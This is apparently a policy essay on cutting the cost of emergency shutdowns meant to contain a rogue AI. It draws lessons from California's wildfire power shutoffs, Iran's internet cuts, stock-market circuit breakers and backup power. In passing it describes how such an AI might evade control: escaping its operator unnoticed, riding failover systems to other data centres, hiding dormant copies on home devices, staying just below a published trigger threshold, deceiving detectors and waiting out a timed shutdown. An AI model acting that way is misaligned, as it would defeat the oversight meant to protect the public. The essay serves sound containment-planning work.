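The largest savings would come from shutting down less. Feldgoise and colleagues call narrow measures surgical and broad ones blunt, and explain that the type of incident limits the choice between them. If a criminal is misusing a commercial AI model, the company can cancel the criminal's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, authorities may need several broader measures at once. Tracing a rogue AI to one data centre would save more than any stockpile could, because on the estimates above, a day without one data centre costs less than a thousandth as much as a day without power across most of the United States.

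Hardware controls could make cuts smaller still. Barnett and colleagues list several that operators could install in data centres, such as off switches on individual chips, limits on the connections between chips, and ways to tell from outside what kind of work the computers are doing. With these, an operator might stop a rogue AI without stopping a hospital's records system in the same building.

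Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, argues that putting kill switches in AI chips could cost American chipmakers a lot and raise the price of computing around the world. Customers would also worry that the US government could turn off their computers. Castro was objecting to switches meant to enforce export controls, but buyers might be just as suspicious of an emergency switch. If they bought chips from other countries instead, the switch would cover fewer of the machines that a rogue AI could use.

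Once a blunt measure had stopped an AI, authorities could replace it with a narrower one. Gruetzemacher suggests that after a power cut, officials could disable the networks before restoring electricity, so that the AI stayed contained. People would then have light, water and refrigeration while the search continued. By Iran's method, a country whose digital economy produces a tenth of its output would lose about a tenth of its output each day without the internet, compared with about four-fifths in the American blackout model. The true gap would be smaller, because losing the internet hurts other businesses too, but the saving could still be large over several weeks. The approach would fail against robots or other machines that could do harm without a network.

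### Splitting grids and networks into regions

A power grid that can run as separate sections would let a government cut off one region and leave the others on. New Zealand's grid operator changed its network in an emergency during a solar storm in May 2024, following a switching plan it had already prepared. The harmful currents peaked at 113 amps, and calculations suggest they would have reached at least 200 amps without the plan.

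That protection worked in a real storm, but its potential savings are estimated from a model. For an extreme storm, Oughton and colleagues estimate that measures such as planned switching and separating parts of the grid could avoid up to NZ$330 in losses for every NZ$1 spent, while devices that block the currents could avoid up to NZ$34. Neither ratio applies to an AI shutdown, in which the government itself would cut the power. But the ratios suggest that preparing to run a grid in sections can be inexpensive, and customers would probably pay for it through their electricity bills.

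Iran has done something similar with its internet by building a separate domestic network. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka describe this network as the basis for long shutdowns because it keeps government and critical services running. They measured only Iran's connection to the outside world, so their data can't show how well this worked. SBS (2026) reports that the domestic network was slow and gave people a few basic services. The $40 million estimate may therefore already be lower because of the network, and a country without one could lose more.

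Iran may also be a real case of a government becoming bolder as shutdowns became easier to bear. Its 2019 shutdown lasted about a week. After the January 2026 shutdown, digital businesses met senior officials, which led to a programme to keep selected businesses connected during future cuts. News of the programme came out in late February, days before an 86-day shutdown began, and 91,000 holders of commercial licences became eligible in April. The timing proves little, because war broke out at the same time and could by itself have led a frightened government to act. The case still fits Gruetzemacher's claim, but it is an unwelcome example, because the January shutdown coincided with protests in which thousands of people died.

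A democracy that copied this design would take a serious risk. Iran could disconnect quickly because its international traffic passes through state-controlled gateways. Building such gateways elsewhere would make it easier to contain a rogue AI, but it would also make it easier for a future government to silence its critics. A domestic network also would not stop an AI already inside it.

### Keeping people alive during a shutdown

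Most other preparation would save lives without saving much output. Food stored at home can keep workers alive, but a factory without electricity still produces nothing. A leader who had prepared well might therefore still face losses of $40 billion a day, but far fewer deaths.

Essential services need ways to work without networks. In Iran, the government's efforts to block secure connections could disrupt payment systems, corporate email and the extra security codes people need to log in. Hospital staff who log in through a cloud service could be locked out of patient records even if the hospital's generators were running. Local logins and printed lists of patients' medicines would prevent the worst disruption. In May 2021, Ireland's health service switched off its computers nationwide to contain ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. Emergency care continued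 with paper records, but hospitals cancelled many appointments and full recovery took about four months.

Backup power is already common in hospitals, but fuel limits how long it lasts. A hospital that uses one megawatt would burn roughly 6,700 litres of diesel a day, worth about $7,000 at $1 a litre. Ten more days of fuel would cost about $70,000, plus the cost of tanks to hold it. Water companies need generators for their pumps and enough treatment chemicals to get through a break in deliveries. Hospitals and utilities that pay for these preparations themselves get little in return unless a long emergency happens, so many will prepare only if the government requires it or helps to pay.

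The preparation patients need depends on their treatment. Most insulin keeps for about four weeks without a fridge, so a diabetic patient with an extra month's supply could get through a fairly long blackout. Health services and insurers would have to pay for that month in advance and let patients use the oldest stock first. Dialysis can't be stored, so patients who need it several times a week would depend on a clinic with its own power and water.

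Communications also need backups, since officials would have to direct the response and reassure the public without the usual networks. Battery-powered radios and simple printed instructions could partly replace those networks. They would also make containment more likely to succeed, because the people hunting the AI could still coordinate.

Gruetzemacher cites three studies on food. In *Feeding everyone* (2015), Denkenberger and Pearce calculate whether humanity could survive for five years after a catastrophe destroyed most harvests. They conclude that growing mushrooms on wood, extracting food from leaves and feeding natural gas to edible bacteria could feed everyone, given careful planning and worldwide cooperation. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, by Jehn and colleagues (2025), models trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. If a worldwide loss of infrastructure cut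 harvests as much as a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would, most countries would lose 25 to 50% of their imports of these crops. In *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, Wescombe and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to take such failures more seriously. Gruetzemacher writes that no state has acted on this research.

These studies are about harvests that fail for a year or more, which is a worse problem than most shutdowns would cause. In a three-week blackout, the grain would still be in its silos, but lorries might lack fuel, and freezers and card payments would stop working. Some of the emergency foods need factories, which would be hard to build or run without power. The studies are relevant to a global shutdown that lasts into the next growing season.

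For a shorter shutdown, ordinary food stored near people's homes would be more useful. About 0.6 kilograms of dry rice a day provides enough energy for an adult. Two weeks' supply for 340 million Americans would weigh about 2.9 million tonnes and cost about $1.4 billion at $500 a tonne, less than the estimated cost of a single hour in the American blackout model. Storage and distribution would add to the cost, and people would need clean water and fuel to cook the rice. The government could buy the food centrally, or households could keep their own if they could afford it.

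| Preparation | Who would probably pay | Evidence that it reduces harm |
|---|---|---|
| Second copies of important systems | The companies and agencies that own them | Demonstrated in ordinary outages |
| Paper records and local logins | Hospitals and utilities | Demonstrated in Ireland, with long delays |
| Generators and fuel | Hospitals and water companies, with public help | Demonstrated for short blackouts, not for weeks |
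| A grid that can run in sections | Electricity customers | Emergency switching demonstrated; savings modelled |
| A separate domestic network | The state | Used in Iran; savings not measured |
| Extra medicines | Health services and insurers | Plausible; no measurement for a shutdown |
| Food for a failed harvest | Governments | Modelled only |

No country has shown that it could keep its people alive through a national blackout lasting weeks. Leaders therefore have good reason to fear that a shutdown would be catastrophic, and an official who assured them otherwise would be relying on modeling.

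### Growing dependence on AI

Stopping AI will do more damage as people come to rely on it more. Gruetzemacher describes a slow loss of control in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills, or can no longer agree to switch it off. Stocks of food and fuel wouldn't replace lost skills. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read its scans at night and stops employing radiologists for that shift. A generator would keep the scanner working during a shutdown, but nobody would be there to interpret the images.

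Growing dependence on AI could cancel the benefits of preparation. If it raised the harm from a shutdown by 15% a year, the harm would double in five years, and a programme that halved it would only return it to its original level. Cost estimates also go out of date as dependence grows. The American blackout study is from 2017, when far fewer businesses used AI.

Employers could have some staff keep practising their skills, as airlines do when they require pilots to fly by hand. But this means paying people to do work that a machine does at lower cost, and a company that did it voluntarily could lose business to one that didn't, so regulators might have to require it for essential services. Reducing dependence on one supplier is easier. A business that can switch quickly to another company's model would lose little if the government shut down its current one, though this wouldn't help if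 every advanced model had to stop at once.

### When backups protect the AI

Backup systems can also keep a rogue AI running, as a data centre's own generators would during a blackout. Many companies set up their software to move automatically to another site if one fails. If a rogue agent is running under a customer's account, the same setup could move it to a site that is still running.

In September 2026 Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink satellite terminals became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026) points out that this would stop hospitals and water pumps, while terminals with batteries or generators might stay online. Hakami may only have wanted to discourage people from buying terminals. But a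 government trying to shut down a rogue AI with its own power supply would face the same choice, and the blackout would hurt the public more than the AI.

More backup power could make a shutdown both less harmful and less effective, in which case governments might be no more willing to order one. Household batteries pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since they could also power any AI copies hidden on home devices.

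Governments can avoid much of this by choosing where to put backup generators. Generators at hospitals and pumping stations protect people without powering a data centre, as long as the hospital doesn't keep its essential computers in one. Data centre generators could have manual off switches that officials know how to reach. In an emergency, the government could also send fuel to hospitals and withhold it from data centres. A data centre with two days of fuel would then shut down after two days, which might be too long to wait if the AI was spreading quickly.

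## Emergency stops in use: what happens when stopping is planned and made cheaper

Electricity companies in California regularly switch off some power lines before dry, windy weather arrives, because a branch blown onto a live line can start a fire that destroys a town. These public safety power shutoffs leave customers without electricity to prevent a fire that might never have started. They have become much less disruptive since 2019, so they offer a rare chance to see whether people stop something more readily when stopping does less harm.

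### California's wildfire shutoffs

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies electricity to most of northern and central California. In early November 2018 it warned about 70,000 customers that it might cut their power because of high winds, but left the power on. On 8 November one of its lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The planned shutoff would probably not have covered that long-distance, high-voltage line. Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, write that $30 billion in wildfire liabilities drove the company into bankruptcy in 2019.

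PG&E cut the power seven times that year. One shutoff in October affected more than 700,000 homes and businesses and an estimated 2 million people. Marybel Batjer, president of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E, called the result "an unacceptable situation that should never be repeated" and blamed both the size of the shutoff and PG&E's handling of it (CPUC, 2019). The regulator placed staff in the utilities' emergency centres and opened an investigation that November, according to CPUC's *October 2019 PSPS Events*. In June 2021 it found that PG&E and two other utilities had broken its guidelines, and it ordered financial remedies (Larson, *CPUC faults utilities for failing to protect public safety*, 2021).

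PG&E responded mainly by making each shutoff smaller. It installed switches that divide a long line into sections, so it could cut power to a windy ridge and leave the valley below connected. By the end of 2021 it had almost 1,200 of these switches, along with 1,313 weather stations to show where the wind was dangerous. The results below come from PG&E's *Workshop on Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS)* (2022), except for the averages per shutoff, which are calculated from them.

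| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutoffs | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Customers cut off | 2,014,000 | 653,000 | 80,400 |
| Average customers per shutoff | 288,000 | 109,000 | 16,000 |
| Average length of outage | 43 hours | 35 hours | 31 hours |
| Damage and hazards found on lines | 722 | 257 | 442 |

The shutoffs also became more accurate. Before PG&E restores power, its crews look for wind damage and for hazards, such as a branch hanging in the wires, that could have started a fire. They found one problem for every 180 customers cut off in 2021, compared with one for about every 2,800 in 2019.

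Milder weather explains some of the fall in customers affected, but probably not most of it. The strongest gust was 102 miles per hour in both 2019 and 2021, although a single gust is weak evidence about a whole season. PG&E cut off 68% fewer customers in 2020 than in 2019. It estimated that the fall would have been 55% if the weather in the two years had been similar, according to myMotherLode, a local news site.

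Backup power contributed very little to this. During a shutoff in June 2025, backup generators kept the power on for three customers, compared with 61,248 who stayed connected because the lines were divided, according to PG&E's *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026). PG&E has also given portable batteries to people who depend on medical equipment, and in 2021 it opened 92 centres where people could charge devices and collect water. The batteries and centres presumably made the outages easier to bear, but nobody has measured how much harm they prevented.

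### Whether cheaper shutoffs led to more of them

PG&E did not order more shutoffs once each one hurt fewer people. It had none in 2022 (PG&E, 2023), six in 2024, by the dates it gave the regulator, and four in 2025. So the usual worry that people will overuse a stop when it does less harm has not come true here, at least in the number of shutoffs.

The seven shutoffs of 2019 fit Gruetzemacher's claim less well. PG&E had cut the power only once in 2018, and it became far more willing to do so while shutoffs were still at their most disruptive, because the penalty for doing nothing had risen. The company had just gone bankrupt over fires, so it had good reason to accept angry customers rather than risk more fires. It also turned out to be fairly safe from those customers, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that sought compensation for the 2019 shutoffs.

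Several things changed together after 2019, so the effect of cost can't be isolated from the record. PG&E strengthened poles and covered wires, which raised the threshold for a shutoff, according to the local news site SFBay. But in 2021 the company also began to count the risk of trees falling onto lines, which could justify shutoffs that its earlier criteria would not have. The other large utilities always cut off fewer people than PG&E, but their numbers rose slowly until 2020, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *California Utilities Shut Off Power for Fewer People*.

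PG&E now considers cost directly when deciding whether to shut off power. *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026) sets out the procedure. The company first checks for minimum conditions, including sustained wind above 19 miles per hour, humidity below 30% and dry vegetation. It then considers a shutoff if the modeled chance of a catastrophic fire is high enough, if simulations show tall, fast-moving flames, or if inspectors have found a fault that remains unrepaired.

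A separate calculation divides the harm that a shutoff is expected to prevent by the harm it would do, and a ratio above one supports cutting the power. To estimate deaths from the shutoff, PG&E uses customer-minutes without power and the death rates in past blackouts, including New York's in 2003. It gives extra weight to customers with medical needs. This calculation is close to the cost-loss rule. If a new switch lets PG&E keep half of a line's customers connected without adding to the fire risk, the estimated harm from the shutoff falls and the ratio is more likely to exceed one, as Gruetzemacher would expect.

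The calculation is not binding, however. Because it simulates only the first eight hours of a fire, it can badly understate the danger, so PG&E's chief meteorologist for the event may recommend a shutoff even when the result is below one.

In July 2026, PG&E cut power to 5,186 customers because of a wind from the sea, which does not normally justify a shutoff. The forecast worsened too late for the company to send its first official warnings on time, two to three days ahead. It kept about 22,784 other customers connected and restored power to everyone within 24 hours of the weather clearing. Crews found no damage or hazards, but the city of Mill Valley, which had not had a shutoff since 2019, still supported the decision and reported no complaints from residents.

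A company that expected another shutoff like October 2019's might have hesitated to cut power in such unusual weather and with so little notice. PG&E's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Pre-Season Report* also records the company's first May shutoff. Both events are consistent with smaller shutoffs having made PG&E more willing to act, but a dry year could also have caused them.

Smaller shutoffs can also miss the danger. One day in October 2019, PG&E disconnected customers at noon but left a nearby high-voltage transmission line on. At 9:20 that evening, a fault on the line started California's largest wildfire of the year, according to *Security Constrained Optimal Power Shutoff* (2023). A government that cut off only the data centres it suspected would cause less disruption than with a full shutdown, but it would take the same kind of risk, because it might leave open the one connection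 through which the AI system could do harm.

### Hawaii before the Maui fire

Hawaiian Electric, the utility that supplies Maui, knew about California's shutoffs but had no programme of its own in August 2023. On the morning of 8 August, during high winds and a fire-weather warning, a broken power line started a fire near the town of Lahaina. Firefighters believed they had put it out, but it flared up again that afternoon and destroyed much of the town, killing 102 people.

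The company's chief executive, Shelee Kimura, afterwards defended the decision not to shut off the power, partly because of the harm a shutoff could do. She pointed out that the pumps that supply firefighters with water need electricity, as do some patients' medical devices. Backup generators at the pumping stations would have solved the first problem, which gives Gruetzemacher some support. But Kimura also said that a shutoff had to be coordinated with the emergency services, and the company had no programme for doing that, so anyone who wanted to cut the power that morning would have had to improvise.

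Hawaiian Electric started a shutoff programme in July 2024, eleven months after the fire. Blackouts were not much less harmful than before, but the fire had changed what people expected to happen if they did nothing, as the Camp Fire had for PG&E and the Armero disaster had for the Colombian authorities.

### Two limited stops in 2026

People acted sooner in two recent cases where they could stop part of a system and leave the rest running. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept giving more than half a million rides a week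 on city streets.

The state acted on what the cars had done, without waiting for someone to be hurt. That was easier because it could ban one kind of driving and did not have to close the whole service. It also knew where the cars were and whom to order. Even so, the ban may have had a hidden cost. Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, so a passenger who took an ordinary taxi along the freeway instead may have been in more danger. (The figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, and the safety record on freeways alone could be different.)

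The other case began on 21 October, when the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws (*PHP rushes out emergency patches*, The Next Web, October 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, TechTarget, December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but no mass attacks had been reported (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, SC Media UK, October 2026).

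These organisations accepted the disruption of taking their websites offline before there was any visible harm. They needed nobody's permission because the websites were their own, and they knew they could reopen once they had installed the fixes. A government that shut down networks to contain a rogue AI would disrupt other people's activities, and it would have no comparable way to know when to end the shutdown. These examples also don't show how most organisations behaved, since a website that stayed open would not have made the news.

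### Stops that nobody has to order

PG&E also has a kind of shutoff that nobody has to order on the day. On high-risk days it makes the safety equipment on its power lines more sensitive, so that if a branch touches a wire, the current stops within a tenth of a second. PG&E tried this on about half of its lines in high-risk areas in 2021 and extended it to all of them in 2022.

Warner and colleagues compared high-risk days before and after the change, using a model to adjust for differences in fire risk. They estimated that the sensitive settings reduced the chance that a line would start a fire by 82% (95% confidence interval: 67 to 90%). Even after counting the cost of the resulting outages, they found the settings far cheaper per building saved than burying the lines or clearing more trees. They estimate that the new settings and planned shutoffs together could save about $30 billion that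 PG&E would otherwise spend on burying lines to get the same reduction in risk.

Here, a cheap way to cut power did lead to many more outages. CPUC describes frequent outages that come without notice and can last for hours or days. The extra outages seem worth it on Warner and colleagues' figures, though they acknowledge that putting a single price on lost electricity has shortcomings. They also point out that utilities earn a regulated return on their investments, which gives a company a reason to prefer an expensive buried line to a cheap change of settings. A government that wants cheaper ways to stop AI systems may find that its suppliers also prefer more expensive ones.

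Nuclear reactors work on the same principle, with control rods that drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Many reactors require at least two separate sensors to agree, so one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. An AI trigger could use several independent detectors in the same way, though a rogue AI might be able to deceive them all at once. The fuel in a reactor stays dangerously hot after the reaction stops. The reactors at Fukushima in Japan shut down automatically when the 2011 earthquake struck, then melted down after the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems.

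### Trading halts and the trouble with a known threshold

A pre-set trigger needs a threshold, and stock markets have the most experience in choosing one. American exchanges suspend all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below its previous close:

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
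| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. Regulators and exchanges set a higher threshold for the more disruptive halt, so they weighed the disruption when they wrote the rule and nobody has to weigh it during a crash. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On the worst of those days the index closed down 12%, but it never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

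China's version lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, the second time after only about a quarter of an hour of actual trading. The regulator suspended the scheme that night.

The regulator said the threshold had acted like a magnet. Once prices fell by 5%, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them selling until the next day, so they rushed to sell first and pushed prices down faster. The timing fits this explanation, since on 7 January the second halt came within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, including bad economic news and a falling currency, and the index kept falling after the scheme ended, losing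 about a fifth of its value over the month. The thresholds were also badly chosen. Chinese share prices had often fallen by 5% in a day during 2015, and the gap between the two thresholds was a third as wide as the American one.

A published trigger for an AI shutdown could cause a similar rush. If people knew the power would go off when an official alert reached level four, many would withdraw cash and buy fuel at level three, using up supplies the country needed for the shutdown itself. A rogue AI could also learn the threshold and stay just below it. Keeping the threshold secret would help with both problems, but then the public could not judge whether it was sensible.

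Thresholds also go out of date. American exchanges once halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by a fixed number of points. As share prices rose, that number became a smaller percentage of the index, and in October 1997 a fall of about 7% closed the market early. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. A trigger set at a fixed number of infected computers, or a fixed sum in damage, would need regular revision for the same reason.

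### Why the most destructive measures need a person

Lowering the cost of a shutdown should matter most where a person has to authorise it, because the cost of an automatic stop can influence only the people who set its trigger. Gruetzemacher thinks a person should generally have to authorise the most destructive measures (Class 2) because of the harm a false alarm would do.

A detector that checks for a rogue AI once a day and gives a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks would cause a needless shutdown about every 27 years. If each shutdown closed a single 100-megawatt data centre for a day, the average cost would be about $0.4 million to $1.3 million a year, on the earlier estimates. If each shutdown cut power to two-thirds of Americans for a day, the average would be about $1.5 billion and 90 deaths a year. A person who spent an hour checking the alarm could prevent many of those deaths.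 A hostile government, or the AI itself, might also set off the trigger deliberately to black out the country without attacking the grid.

PG&E divides its own stops in much the same way. Equipment makes the small power cuts automatically, and a company officer decides on the large ones.

Gruetzemacher allows exceptions for extreme cases in which people can no longer carry out the containment themselves. An automatic trigger with a very high threshold might then be useful, and operators who had lost contact with the people in charge might need a standing instruction to shut down. That instruction is reasonable if losing contact means that the government has lost control. But at Armero, an ordinary thunderstorm cut communications, so operators would need further evidence before shutting down.

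Gruetzemacher also wants circuit-breakers to fail safe, meaning that they should disconnect the system if someone tampers with them. That suits a data centre, but on a national grid any fault in the circuit-breaker could cause a blackout.

### Deciding in advance who may act

A middle option between an automatic trigger and a decision by a head of government is to authorize someone else in advance. California's utilities can shut off power without the governor's approval each time, under standing rules that the regulator wrote in 2012 and extended in 2017, according to a CPUC presentation. At PG&E, the officer in charge decides after hearing from the meteorologist.

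In return, after each shutoff the company must report its reasons, the alternatives it considered and the complaints it received. The regulator can punish it long afterwards, as in the settlement over PG&E's 2021 shutoffs recorded in CPUC's *Resolution SED-12* (2024). This lets an official act within minutes and still answer for the decision. Without such authority, a warning can be passed between offices for the whole emergency, as with the request for fighter jets on 11 September 2001.

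A government could give similar permission for small AI shutdowns. The bills now before the US Congress would mostly leave those decisions to a cabinet secretary or a new regulator. For example, a duty officer could have the power to isolate a data centre if two independent sources reported that an AI system there was copying itself to outside machines. The officer would report to a judge the next day.

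For a measure that cut the power to a whole region, governments might do better to delegate only the first few hours. Suppose the grid operator could order a shutdown of up to 12 hours and only the prime minister could extend it. Some patients might die even in that time, but most of the harm from a blackout comes later. The prime minister would then decide whether to leave the power off, rather than whether to cut it. Most politicians in the experiments preferred whichever option was described as the status quo, which in this case would be leaving the power off.

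That could also make a mistaken shutdown last too long. Requiring the power to come back after 12 hours unless the prime minister objected would reduce this danger, but any surviving copy of the AI could then wait out the 12 hours.

### Practising the restart

People are more willing to switch something off when they trust that they can switch it on again. PG&E restores power in a fixed order: its meteorologists declare that the weather has cleared, crews inspect the lines on foot and by helicopter, and operators reconnect customers. This took an average of 17 hours in 2019, 12 in 2021, and 3.6 in July 2026. The 2026 shutoff was far smaller, so practice can't explain the whole drop. In spring 2026, the company rehearsed both shutoff and recovery in one discussion exercise and one full-scale drill with outside agencies.

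A British power cut shows what can go wrong without that kind of rehearsal. On 9 August 2019, after two large generators failed, automatic equipment disconnected about a million customers to protect the rest of the grid. Power was back within about 45 minutes, but the disturbance had shut down some trains near London that their drivers could not restart, and passengers waited hours for technicians to arrive. An AI shutdown would probably cause many such unexpected failures at once, in hospitals, factories and water systems that nobody had tried to restart after a complete stop.

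Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode", with limited functions, until investigators have checked them. This would let some services return before the search was complete. The search would still be harder than a PG&E crew's inspection of its power lines, because investigators can't see a dormant copy of an AI system on someone's laptop the way a crew can see a branch on a wire, and the system may try to hide.

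PG&E also had 18 shutoffs in three years to learn from. No government could practise a national blackout that often, but companies already switch off individual AI models and data centres for reasons such as faults and maintenance. If officials treated some of those shutdowns as drills, they could measure how long it took to reach the operator, to confirm that the system had stopped and to restore service to the other customers.
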